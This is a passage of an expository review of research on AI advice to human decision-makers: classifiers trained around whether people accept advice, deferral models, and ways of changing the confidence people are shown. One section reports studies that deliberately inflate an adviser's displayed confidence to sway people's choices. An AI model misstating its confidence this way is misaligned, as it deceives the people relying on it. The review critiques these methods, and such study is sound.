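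Other researchers have saved effort by using human models that predict less. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a system that only decides when to show advice. The researchers trained it on 6,250 stored predictions that people had made about defendants without machine help, which they expanded to about 40,000 through simulation. Stored predictions are free to reuse, but they can show only where people go wrong alone, not how people react to advice. In *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), the human model predicts only whether the person will accept a recommendation. The system offers advice only when the predicted chance of acceptance is at least 50%.

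## Classifiers trained for a person who accepts or overrides them

*Mind Composed with Machine* needed thousands of human decisions because it assumed almost nothing about how people respond to advice. A method that needs fewer is to assume a simple rule for how the person behaves and train the machine on that rule. Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar, Eric Horvitz and Daniel Weld used this method in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*. Their machine is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "will repay" and "will default". It shows the decision-maker a recommendation and a confidence score, and she either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case herself.

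### When she should accept

A right decision adds 1 to the person's utility, and a wrong one subtracts β, which is at least 1. Solving the case herself also subtracts λ for time and effort, whether or not she gets it right.

| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the recommendation | 1 | −β |
| Solves the case herself | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let c be the model's stated confidence, which she takes at face value as the chance that the recommendation is right. Let a be her own accuracy when she solves a case. Her average payoffs are then

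accepting: c − (1 − c)β = (1 + β)c − β

solving: a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

She should accept when the first is at least as large as the second. Cancelling −β and dividing by 1 + β gives the rule:

c ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

Suppose she is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9), the effort of solving a case takes away half the value of a right answer (λ = 0.5), and a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains (β = 1). The threshold is 0.9 − 0.5/2 = 0.65. At exactly 65% confidence, accepting the recommendation and solving the case herself are both worth 0.3 on average. She should therefore accept recommendations between 65% and 90% confidence, even though they are less reliable than her own judgement, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. If a mistake lost five times as much as a right answer gained, the threshold would rise to about 0.82.

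### Accuracy that the team never uses

Below the threshold she ignores the recommendation, so whether it was right doesn't affect her payoff. With the numbers above, she averages 0.3 on these cases. If the model's confidence in a case rises to 95%, and it is right 95% of the time at that confidence, she accepts and her average payoff rises to 0.9.

Ordinary training doesn't account for when a person will accept a classifier's answer. Classifiers usually learn by minimising log-loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true answer. Raising p from 50% to 60% reduces log-loss but changes nothing for a person who accepts the model's answer only when its confidence is at least 65%.

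The difference matters only when the model can't be right about everything. A classifier that separates two categories with a straight line may only be able to improve on some cases by getting worse on others. Training should then give up accuracy on cases that the person will solve anyway, as it did for model B in the invented example.

Bansal and his co-authors turned this into a training objective. For each training case, the model earns

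(1 + β)p − β if its confidence reaches the threshold, and

(1 + β)a − β − λ if it doesn't.

They call the average of these scores the expected team utility. They also measured empirical utility, the average payoff from the table above when the simulated person follows the rule.

### Higher expected utility, lower payoffs

The researchers used four real datasets (two on credit risk, one on whether defendants would reoffend and one on deaths in hospital) and two artificial ones, Moons and Scenario1. For each, they trained a classifier on log-loss and then retrained it on expected team utility. The table gives the results for their linear classifiers, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. The person is assumed to be always right when she solves a case (a = 1), and the other settings are λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a threshold of 0.75. Each cell shows the log-loss model first and the retrained one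 second.

| Data | Model's accuracy | Expected utility | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Moons | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
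| Scenario1 | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

Expected utility rose on five of the six datasets, usually with some loss of accuracy. On Scenario1 and the hospital data, the retrained model made more high-confidence predictions and gave up accuracy on cases the person would solve, as intended. But the average payoff fell on all four real datasets, and did so again when the researchers used small neural networks. Only Scenario1, which the researchers had designed to illustrate the idea, showed a clear improvement in both expected utility and average payoff.

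The researchers describe this as a known problem in machine learning, where improving one measure of success fails to improve another. They defend expected utility as the right standard for decisions under uncertainty and say that it rewards calibrated confidence, but training on this score can reward overconfidence. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a group of cases and states 80% confidence. With β = 1, it scores 0.6 on each right answer and −0.6 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.36. If it claims 100% confidence instead, its average score rises to 0.6, although the person accepts the same recommendations and receives the same payoffs. Overconfidence is especially risky when the person is supposed to take the model's confidence at face value.

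This also changes how to interpret the results on FICO and reoffending. The retrained model learned to give low-confidence predictions on every case, so the person solved them all herself and earned 0.5. The researchers took this as a sign that some tasks are better done without machine advice, because the ordinary model's expected utility was below 0.5. But the average payoff with the ordinary model was 0.575 on FICO and 0.520 on reoffending, both above the 0.5 she earned alone, so retraining had removed useful advice.

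Training was also difficult. A new classifier starts with random weights, so its confidence is low and nearly every case falls below the threshold, where the score is constant. Small changes to the weights then have no effect on the score, and gradient descent has no direction to follow. The researchers avoided this problem by starting from the fully trained log-loss model. An alternative objective, which matched log-loss above the threshold and stayed constant below it, did not reliably raise the average payoff.

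To check whether gradient descent had caused the disappointing payoffs, the researchers reduced each real dataset to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively through linear classifiers. The classifiers with the highest expected utility still had lower payoffs than the log-loss models on every dataset except Scenario1. When the researchers searched for the highest average payoff instead, they found better classifiers for four of the six datasets, with gains of 0.005 to 0.068 on new cases, so the training objective had sometimes missed a better adviser.

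The gains in expected utility also depended on the person's accuracy and the penalty for mistakes. On the hospital data, the gain was 0.066 for a person who was always right and 0.111 for one who was right 90% of the time, because a less accurate person accepts more recommendations. On most datasets, the gain shrank when the penalty for mistakes was raised.

No people took part in any of these experiments. The researchers chose a, λ and β themselves and assumed a person who calculates her best option, is equally accurate on every case and fully trusts the stated confidence. They suggest that later work could use a more realistic decision rule, such as one where the person accepts a confident recommendation only some of the time. They also warn that the current rule could be dangerous in practice, because it describes someone who stops thinking about a case whenever the machine is confident.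 She would keep the final say but might not notice when the machine failed in an unexpected way.

### Training a model that can ask for help

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, had applied a similar idea to a different arrangement, in which the machine receives each case first and either answers alone or incurs a penalty to consult a person. The person doesn't choose when to step in and may not be involved in most cases. But the training problem is similar, because the model's accuracy matters less on cases that a person will handle.

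They compared two ways of building such a system. The first, which they call discriminative, learns a classifier m and a separate function q, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a case calls for a person. If h is the person's answer and C is the cost of asking, the training loss for a case is

ℓ(y, q·h + (1 − q)·m(x)) + C·q

During training, the system's answer is a blend of the person's and the model's, with weight q on the person's. When q is close to 1, the model's answer barely affects the loss, so training concentrates on the cases where q is low. In use, the system either asks the person and adopts their answer, or doesn't ask and gives the model's.

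The second approach estimates the value of asking the person. One model predicts the true answer from the case, another predicts the person's answer from the case, and a third predicts the true answer from both the case and the person's answer. The system uses these models to calculate how good its decision would be with and without the person's answer, and it asks when the expected improvement is larger than the penalty for asking.

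Developers can train the parts of either system separately, making each as accurate as possible, or train them together for the best final result. Wilder and colleagues tested whether training the parts together was better. They used stored answers from real people who never interacted with the system.

One dataset came from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers sort pictures of galaxies into types. A single volunteer's label served as the human answer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the truth. The other dataset, CAMELYON16, contained images of lymph node tissue from women with a history of breast cancer. Pathologists looked for signs that the cancer had spread, some of them under realistic time pressure, and an expert with unlimited time provided the true answer.

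The total loss counts both errors and a penalty for asking the person. On Galaxy Zoo, training together reduced it by an average of 39% for the simplest value-of-asking models and about 9% for larger ones. On CAMELYON16, the reduction was at most 20% for the simplest models and around 2% for most larger ones. This fits the reasoning above, since training a model with more capacity involves less of a trade-off over which cases to get right. The gains grew when the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. Larger models that had done equally well under both kinds of training then did up to 10% better when trained together.

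The jointly trained model's errors also shifted, as intended, toward images that people classify well. On CAMELYON16, more than 68% of the pathologists' mistakes fell in a group containing just 10% of the images. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, and the jointly trained model on none. But the jointly trained model made more mistakes on another group, where the pathologists were almost always right. Only 127 images had pathologists' answers, however, so the difficult group contained about 13. The evidence from Galaxy Zoo is firmer. On one of the five galaxy types, the jointly trained model was worse than the separately trained one when it worked alone but better once it could consult a volunteer.

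### A test with real people

Unlike these two projects, Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, showed people a retrained model's advice. They object that the earlier work on accepting and overriding assumed people are rational and equally accurate on every case. They instead assume that a person follows her own judgement if her confidence in it is above some threshold, and otherwise accepts the machine's answer. They base this rule on evidence that people tend to accept advice when they are unsure of themselves.

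This makes training much simpler than with expected team utility. The developer keeps the usual loss but weights each training case by the chance that a person would accept advice on it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that weight is 1 minus the person's confidence. A case gets a weight of 0.1 if people are 90% confident on it, and 0.6 if they are 40% confident.

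The task was to sort pictures into ten categories, five for easy objects such as parachutes and five for dog breeds. To estimate confidence, the researchers had 206 people label 500 pictures without help and measured how much they agreed on each one. A neural network then predicted this agreement for the remaining pictures. The researchers stopped training both the standard and the reweighted classifier at about 65% accuracy, close to the human level, because fully trained classifiers would have been too accurate for people to add much.

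In the main experiment, 130 people each labelled 18 pictures with advice from one of the two classifiers.

| Pictures | Standard model alone | Reweighted model alone | People with standard model | People with reweighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The reweighted model was 6 points less accurate than the standard one, but people who used it were 7 points more accurate. This is direct evidence, from real decisions, that a less accurate model can help people more. People using the reweighted model also did slightly better than either model alone, and better than unaided people in the earlier labelling study, who scored 66%. That suggests complementarity, although the unaided people had labelled different pictures.

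The experiment depends on having deliberately limited the classifiers' accuracy. A developer who could train a classifier to near-perfect accuracy on this task would have no reason to give up accuracy on objects to gain accuracy on dogs. The result is most relevant to tasks where the best available model still makes many mistakes and people struggle with different cases than the model does.

### What disagreement does to trust

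A model trained in this way gets worse on the cases people find easy, where they can catch its mistakes. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that people lose trust in the model as a result. Someone who sees it label a parachute as a golf ball may then ignore its advice about dogs, even though she needs help with those.

The main behavioural evidence comes from *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021). In the experiment, 301 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones people tend to feel confident about. In every group, the model's advice was right on 70% of these cases, but it agreed with the majority human answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group. Everyone then saw the same advice on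 ten harder cases. People whose model had agreed with the majority most often changed their answers to match its advice significantly more often than those whose model had agreed least often. They also followed the advice more often when it was wrong, so agreement had made them trust the advice more without making them better at judging it.

But the effect may disappear when people know how good the model is. In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People relied more on the more accurate model, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect on their reliance. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks such as college admissions or long-term investment, where nobody learns for years whether the advice was right. For other tasks, telling people the model's accuracy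 might solve much of the problem.

Amin and colleagues propose a new rule for how people behave, which accounts for their loss of trust in the model. A person follows her own judgement when she is confident. When she is unsure, she accepts the model's advice with probability r, the share of her confident cases on which the model agrees with her.

This can cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose she is right on 50% of the cases she is unsure about. One model is right on 70% of those cases and agrees with her on 90% of her confident ones, so she follows it 90% of the time. Her accuracy on the unsure cases is then 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. Another model is right on 80% of the unsure cases but agrees with her on only 60% of the confident ones, so she follows it only 60% of the time. Her accuracy on the unsure cases is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, which is also 68%.

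Amin and colleagues prove that a single logistic regression model, a simple kind of classifier, can face a steep trade-off between agreement with people and accuracy on the unsure cases. As the model approaches the version that agrees best with people, the accuracy it loses for each further gain in agreement grows without limit, as long as the two goals pull its weights in opposite directions. They conclude that one model is not enough, but that doesn't follow for every kind of model. Agreement matters on one set of cases and accuracy on another, so a sufficiently flexible model that could tell the two sets apart might manage both.

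### Switching between two models

Their remedy is to train two models and choose between them for each case. The aligned model learns to imitate people's answers on cases where they are confident. The complementary model learns the true answers on cases where they are unsure. Ideally, the system would pick the model based on the person's confidence, but it usually doesn't know that, so it shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. The researchers prove that this shortcut is nearly as good as knowing the person's confidence if, among other conditions, the aligned model is always at least as confident as the complementary one on cases where the person is confident.

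They first simulated a college admissions committee. Test scores were the better guide for privileged applicants, whom the committee judged confidently, and school grades were better for the rest. Switching between two models beat using a single model, most of all when the two groups were equal in size and the best rules for judging them differed most. The advantage shrank gradually as the system assigned more applicants to the wrong group. But the comparison favoured the pair of models, because the switching system was also given each applicant's group, while the single model had only grades and test scores.

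The researchers then used the pictures of objects and dogs from the 2024 experiment. They estimated human answers and confidence from the earlier labelling study's data, but simulated the final decisions with their own rule. Simulated people working alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| Machine adviser | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of simulated person with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
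| Aligned model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained on the new rule | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, chosen using the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Two models, chosen by the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

With the shortcut, simulated people did 6.0 points better than with the standard model and 4.2 points better than with the best single model. Some of this improvement may come from better advice rather than greater trust, because the two models together were far more accurate than any other adviser in the table. The researchers had again stopped training early to keep each model near human accuracy, and each is weak alone, but the two cover each other's weaknesses. The pair alone was also 7.5 points more accurate than the simulated person who used it, so letting the machine decide would have given the best accuracy here.

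The simulated people are programmed to lose trust according to the rule, so the simulation can't show whether real people do. The 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt it. Its reweighted model was wrong on more than a third of the easy objects, yet people did much better on the dogs with its help than with the standard model's. In the simulation, a similar complementary model improved on the standard one by only 0.8 points, compared with 7 points for real people. The classifiers were not identical, and 18 pictures may be too few for people to lose trust, but the rule seems to exaggerate how quickly people stop trusting an adviser that makes obvious mistakes.

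The remedy could also make the machine harder to judge. People would learn to trust it on the cases they feel sure about, where the aligned model repeats their own answers, including the wrong ones. They would then also trust the other model's advice, even though their agreement with the aligned model is no evidence that the other model is accurate.

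## Changing the confidence that the person is shown

Retraining a classifier changes which cases it gets right. An easier option is to keep every prediction and change only the confidence displayed next to it. People rely partly on that number when they decide whether to accept a recommendation, so changing it can change their decisions.

Designers usually aim for calibrated confidence, so that recommendations shown at 70% are right 70% of the time. But people don't always use a calibrated number well. Someone who gives the machine's advice too little weight will ignore recommendations she should follow. Researchers have tried to address this by exaggerating the number, or by replacing it with a simpler statement that is still true.

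### Exaggerating the number

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested exaggerating the machine's confidence on four tasks. Participants identified the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether someone's income was above a certain level. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale, with one answer at each end and complete uncertainty in the middle. A marker then showed the machine's answer and confidence on the same scale, and participants could move their pointer in response. Confident answers raised their pay if right and lowered it if wrong.

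The "machine" was the average answer of an earlier group of people, which the researchers used in place of a trained model. Its confidence was roughly calibrated.

The researchers first collected about 7,900 responses from 246 people to learn how they react to advice. People moved the pointer only about half the time, so the researchers built a two-stage model of how people respond. One small neural network predicts whether a person will move the pointer, and a second predicts how far. Both use the person's first answer, the advice, and personal details such as age and education.

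The researchers then used this model to improve the display, as in Mind Composed with Machine, but they had only two numbers to adjust, α and β. Let p be the machine's true confidence in its recommended answer, which is at least 50% when there are two options. Its log-odds are A = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the displayed confidence is

1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the true confidence. Raising α makes the displayed confidence increase faster with the true confidence, and raising β increases the minimum displayed confidence. Neither parameter changes the recommended answer.

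To illustrate, take α = β = 1 and a true confidence of 60%. Then A = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so αA + β ≈ 1.41 and the displayed confidence is about 80%. The same settings give these values:

| True confidence | Displayed confidence |
|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 73% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 96% |

Exaggerating the machine's confidence can help someone who overvalues her own opinion. Suppose she is 75% sure of her answers, is right 75% of the time, and switches to the machine's answer only if its confidence is at least 10 points higher than hers. She would ignore a recommendation shown at its true confidence of 80%, though following it would raise her chance of being right by 5 points. If the display shows that 80% as 92%, she follows the recommendation. But the same display shows 70% as 86%, and following that recommendation lowers her chance of being right by 5 points.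 Whether she gains overall depends on how often each kind of case comes up, so the method needs a good human model.

The fitted version had a large β, so even barely confident recommendations looked much more certain than they were. The researchers tested it on new American participants, 50 for each task, and randomly assigned each person to see either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. They then tested the same settings on British participants, again with 50 per task. Exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings and 1.7 points on the cities, or 5.2 points overall. The accuracy gain was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the American and British data.

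The study's conditions favoured exaggerating the advice's confidence. The advice was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, depending on the task, while people in the first group had scored only 64% to 73% unaided. People could therefore improve by following the advice more often, and the gains were larger on the two tasks with the most accurate advice. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they were unlikely to notice that the confidence was inflated. A loan officer who saw that loans marked "80%" were repaid only 60% of the time might eventually discount all the confidence figures.

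Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their advice "can mislead the user" and say that the method is not currently suitable for practical use. They wanted to show that designers should account for how people respond to advice. Among other limits, they note that they tested no experts and assumed that people would not adapt to the machine over time.

### Giving a true but less precise statement

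Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tried to improve decisions "without deception". Their method replaces an exact score with a true but less informative statement, such as "this applicant's AI score is above 50".

#### How less information can help

In an invented example, a loan officer should approve any loan that is more likely than not to be repaid. The machine's score already accounts for everything in the application, so she would do best to follow it. Instead, she forms her own estimate from the application and combines it with the score, giving 70% of the weight to her estimate and 30% to the score. This counts the application twice and leaves her too close to her first opinion.

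Suppose her estimate is 40% and the score is 55%. Her combined estimate is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 55 = 44.5%, so she wrongly refuses the loan. If she learns only that the score is above 50% and guesses 75%, the middle of that range, her combined estimate becomes 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 75 = 50.5%, and she approves the loan. The table applies the same arithmetic to other cases, with "below 50%" treated as 25%.

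| Her own estimate | Machine's score | Decision with exact score | Decision with broad statement | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 40% | 90% | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 60% | 45% | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 30% | 98% | Approve | Refuse | Approve |

The broad statement groups a weak score with stronger ones, which makes her more willing to act on it, but it also makes a very strong score look weaker. In the last row, an exact score of 98% would have changed her mind, but "above 50%" does not. The method helps overall if scores like 55% are common enough to outweigh those like 98%.

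Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that showing the exact score is best if the person combines information correctly. If she doesn't, and the designer knows what she thinks about the case before she sees the advice, they prove that it is always best to tell her only whether the score is above or below some threshold. Usually the designer doesn't know what she thinks. For that situation, they prove that under certain conditions the best single threshold is close to the score at which someone with only the machine's information would switch from refusing to approving. If wrongly approving and wrongly refusing are equally bad, that score is 50%.

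#### Five ways to advise a loan specialist

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the method on American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The 149 who completed the experiment each practised on ten loan applications and then judged 50 more, ten in each of five conditions. They earned a bonus of 10 cents for every right decision. The applications came from a real lender, Home Credit, and the researchers knew whether each borrower had repaid on time. They told the specialists how the machine worked and how well it performed.

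| What the specialist saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Exact score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists who learned only whether the score was above 50% did 4 percentage points better than with the exact score and 6 points better than without advice. When the researchers adjusted for differences in difficulty between the applications, the gains were 2.9 and 5.7 points. The exact score was not significantly better than no advice. Specialists did no better with the other two thresholds than with the exact score, so less precise advice doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

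The specialists' answers suggest that the method worked for the reason the researchers expected. With the exact score, they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. With the 50% threshold, they tended to follow the message when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and outside that range they stuck with their own view.

They also decided about 7% faster with this message than with the exact score, saving around 3 seconds per application. When offered a choice of advice, 69 specialists chose the exact score, the most popular option, but 45 chose a threshold message and 35 chose no advice, so just over half preferred less information. Those who chose a threshold message were willing to give up an average of 3.8 cents of each 10-cent bonus for it. But when asked for their ideal threshold, many picked one above 50%, which could have reduced their accuracy.

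#### What the specialists added

The specialists had no side information, since the machine had every detail they saw, and their own estimates did not improve the prediction once the machine's score was known. Following the score alone would have been right 82% of the time, 8 percentage points more than the specialists achieved with the best message. Approving every loan would have been right 66% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how to reduce the harm people do by second-guessing a better adviser, but not that the people were needed. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that lenders keep people in charge partly for legal reasons, and they planned further experiments in which people do have side information, such as what an applicant said in an interview.

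The method's benefit may also depend on the task or the people. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found no benefit from coarser scores when online workers checked facts. The workers gave the machine too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement and partly because they underrated the machine. If that is common, exaggerating the machine's confidence addresses the wrong mistake, and showing people how often they themselves are right might work better.

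The benefit of the 50% message also varied among the loan specialists. Men did 4.8 points better with it than with the exact score, but women only 1.4 points better. Using a statistical model of the specialists, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated that choosing a threshold for each one from past decisions would add another 2.5 points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered an experiment to test personal thresholds on real loan officers, but no results appear to have been published.

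### Why calibrated confidence can be hard to use

People who have information the machine lacks may be right to disagree with it, but they can't tell from its confidence when they are. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that this can happen even when the confidence is perfectly calibrated and the person reasons sensibly.

Someone decides "sensibly", in the researchers' sense, if higher confidence never makes her less willing to act. If a doctor would treat a patient when she and the machine are each 70% confident that treatment will help, she should also treat when both are 80% confident. The researchers prove that in infinitely many decision problems, nobody who follows this rule can make the best possible decisions.

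An invented example shows why. A doctor sees 200 patients and, for each one, first decides whether she is doubtful or confident that treatment would help. The machine then shows her a confidence of either 60% or 80%. The table gives the number of patients who would benefit.

| | Machine shows 60% | Machine shows 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 44 of 80 (55%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Doctor is confident | 16 of 20 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
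| All patients | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The machine is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the patients in the first column benefit and 80% of those in the second. But among patients the doctor doubts, those with the higher machine confidence do worse. Perhaps she doubts a strong recommendation only when she has noticed something serious that isn't in the records.

If treating someone who won't benefit is as bad as failing to treat someone who will, she should treat everyone except the 20 patients in the top right cell. That would be right for 144 of the 200 patients, or 72%. But it means treating doubtful cases at 60% and refusing them at 80%, which seems absurd to anyone who can't see the table. If she follows the sensible rule, the best she can do is treat everybody, which is right for 70% of patients.

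The problem disappears if the machine's confidence is aligned with the person's own. They are aligned if the chance of a good outcome never falls when her confidence, the machine's confidence or both go up. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that under perfect alignment some sensible rule always gives the best possible decisions. If alignment is slightly off, the loss is correspondingly small.

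They achieve alignment through multicalibration, which makes confidence calibrated within several groups at once. Here the groups are the levels of the person's own confidence. One way to do it is as follows:

1. Collect past cases with the person's confidence, the machine's confidence and the true outcome.
2. Sort the cases by the person's level of confidence.
3. Within each level, split the cases into equal-sized groups from the lowest machine confidence to the highest.
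4. For a new case, display how often the outcome occurred in the matching group.

In the example, the machine would show the doctor 55% or 40% for the patients she is unsure about and 80% or 90% for those she is confident about, and all of these numbers would be true. She could then treat whenever the number was above 50% and be right 72% of the time.

The doctor must record her own confidence before she sees the machine's. The system also needs enough past cases at each level of confidence, and someone would have to repeat the process if her judgement changed. Her side information now reaches the decision partly through the machine, which has learned how her confidence usually relates to the outcome. In this example, she could follow the displayed number without thinking further, as long as she had thought carefully before seeing it.

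#### Evidence from people

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the theory on data that Vodrahalli's team had collected, 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans. Whatever people had thought at first, they raised their confidence more when the machine's was higher, as the sensible rule would suggest. Alignment was nearly perfect on the city photograph task and worst on the income task. The city task was also the only one of the four on which people with advice judged the cases better than the machine alone.

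This fits the theory, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and nobody had changed the alignment while keeping the task the same. The researchers asked readers to treat their conclusions with caution until someone had run that experiment.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game. Three groups used the same machine but saw different mixes of cards, which changed how closely its confidence aligned with theirs. A fourth group saw the same mix as one of the others, but with the machine's confidence adjusted to improve alignment. Closer alignment was associated with better decisions.

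The 2026 paper examines whether alignment also makes it easier to learn when to trust a machine. Without alignment, a person has to learn the right decision for every combination of her own confidence and the machine's. In the card game, people had four broad levels of confidence and the unadjusted machine had 13, which gives 52 combinations. With alignment, she has to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence. For instance, if she is doubtful, she might act only when the machine's confidence is above 70%.

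The mathematics measures learning by regret, the total value lost compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. With H levels of human confidence, B levels of machine confidence and T decisions, the worst-case regret without alignment grows at least as fast as

√(H · B · T)

With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps it to about

√(H · T · log T)

B has dropped out, so a more finely graded machine score no longer makes learning slower.

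Corvelo Benz and colleagues then ran learning algorithms on stored data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms designed to use alignment learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the income task, where alignment was worst. These learners were computer programs, so the result doesn't guarantee that people would learn faster. The theory also assumes that the person always discovers the true outcome, but a loan officer never finds out whether an applicant she refused would have repaid.

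### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibrated confidence can also be useless for deciding which recommendations to follow. A machine that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it shows 70% confidence on every case, but its confidence is then the same whether it is right or wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) studies how well a machine's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which it calls metacognitive sensitivity.

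They measure it with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

High sensitivity can make up for low accuracy. Suppose a person and her machine are each right 55% of the time, but the machine's confidence shows exactly when it is right. She follows it on those 55% of cases and uses her own judgement on the other 45%, where she is right 55% of the time. She is then right in 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55, or about 80%, of all cases. If the machine were right 66% of the time but its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, she could do no better than follow it every time and score 66%.

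Li and Steyvers derive a general formula for a person who knows how to read the machine's confidence. Let c be her own accuracy, θ the machine's accuracy, and d the gap between the machine's average confidence on right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations on the log-odds scale. Her accuracy with advice is

c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2, logit means log-odds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(r) is the share of the machine's right answers that she rejects because the confidence is too low, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that she rejects. The first part of the formula therefore covers the cases she decides herself, and the second covers the right answers she accepts. The gap d determines the AUC, which equals Φ(d/√2).

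To test the idea, the researchers had 110 people watch short animations of coloured dots and name the most common of four colours. In each of 100 trials, a person answered alone, saw a simulated assistant's answer and confidence, had the chance to change her answer, and then learned the right one. Each of the five assistants had 21 to 23 users. The table compares the results with the formula's prediction for someone who is right 55% of the time on her own, which was the participants' average.

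| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUC | Formula's prediction | People's accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The assistant with 55% accuracy helped people more than three assistants with 66% accuracy, because its confidence was a better guide to when it was right. People who used it reached 78%, far above the 57% they had scored alone and the assistant's own 55%. This is strong evidence of complementarity, which came from showing people informative confidence. People used this information well, but when the more accurate assistants had informative confidence, people used it less well than the formula predicts.

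The advantage depends on the person sometimes being right on her own. If she almost never is, she should follow every recommendation, and only the machine's accuracy matters. The assistants were also simulated, and an AUC of 0.99 is close to perfect. Li and Steyvers found that real language models differ widely in sensitivity, and that a model with low accuracy can have fairly high sensitivity. But improving a particular model's sensitivity usually means changing its design or training.

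Exaggerating the confidence with α and β keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so it gives the person no new information about which recommendations are right. It can only change how strongly she reacts to the information already there.

### Whether exaggeration is necessary

Exaggerated confidence and the 50% message both corrected people's tendency to give too little weight to an adviser more accurate than they were. The gains were similar, about 5 points for the British participants and about 4 points over the exact score for the loan specialists. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same task, so it isn't certain that the true message works as well.

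A smaller experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues gives some reason to think that it could. They gave 100 people the painting task with one of four displays. One display used the original confidence and another used the fitted exaggeration. The other two placed the marker at the same distance from the middle for every painting, equivalent to about 97% confidence in one and 75% in the other, which removed all information about how sure the machine was. The table shows how much accuracy rose after people saw the advice, adjusted for differences in their first answers.

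| Display | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original confidence | 19.0 points |
| Fitted exaggeration | 28.5 points |
| Fixed at about 97% | 29.1 points |
| Fixed at 75% | 26.5 points |

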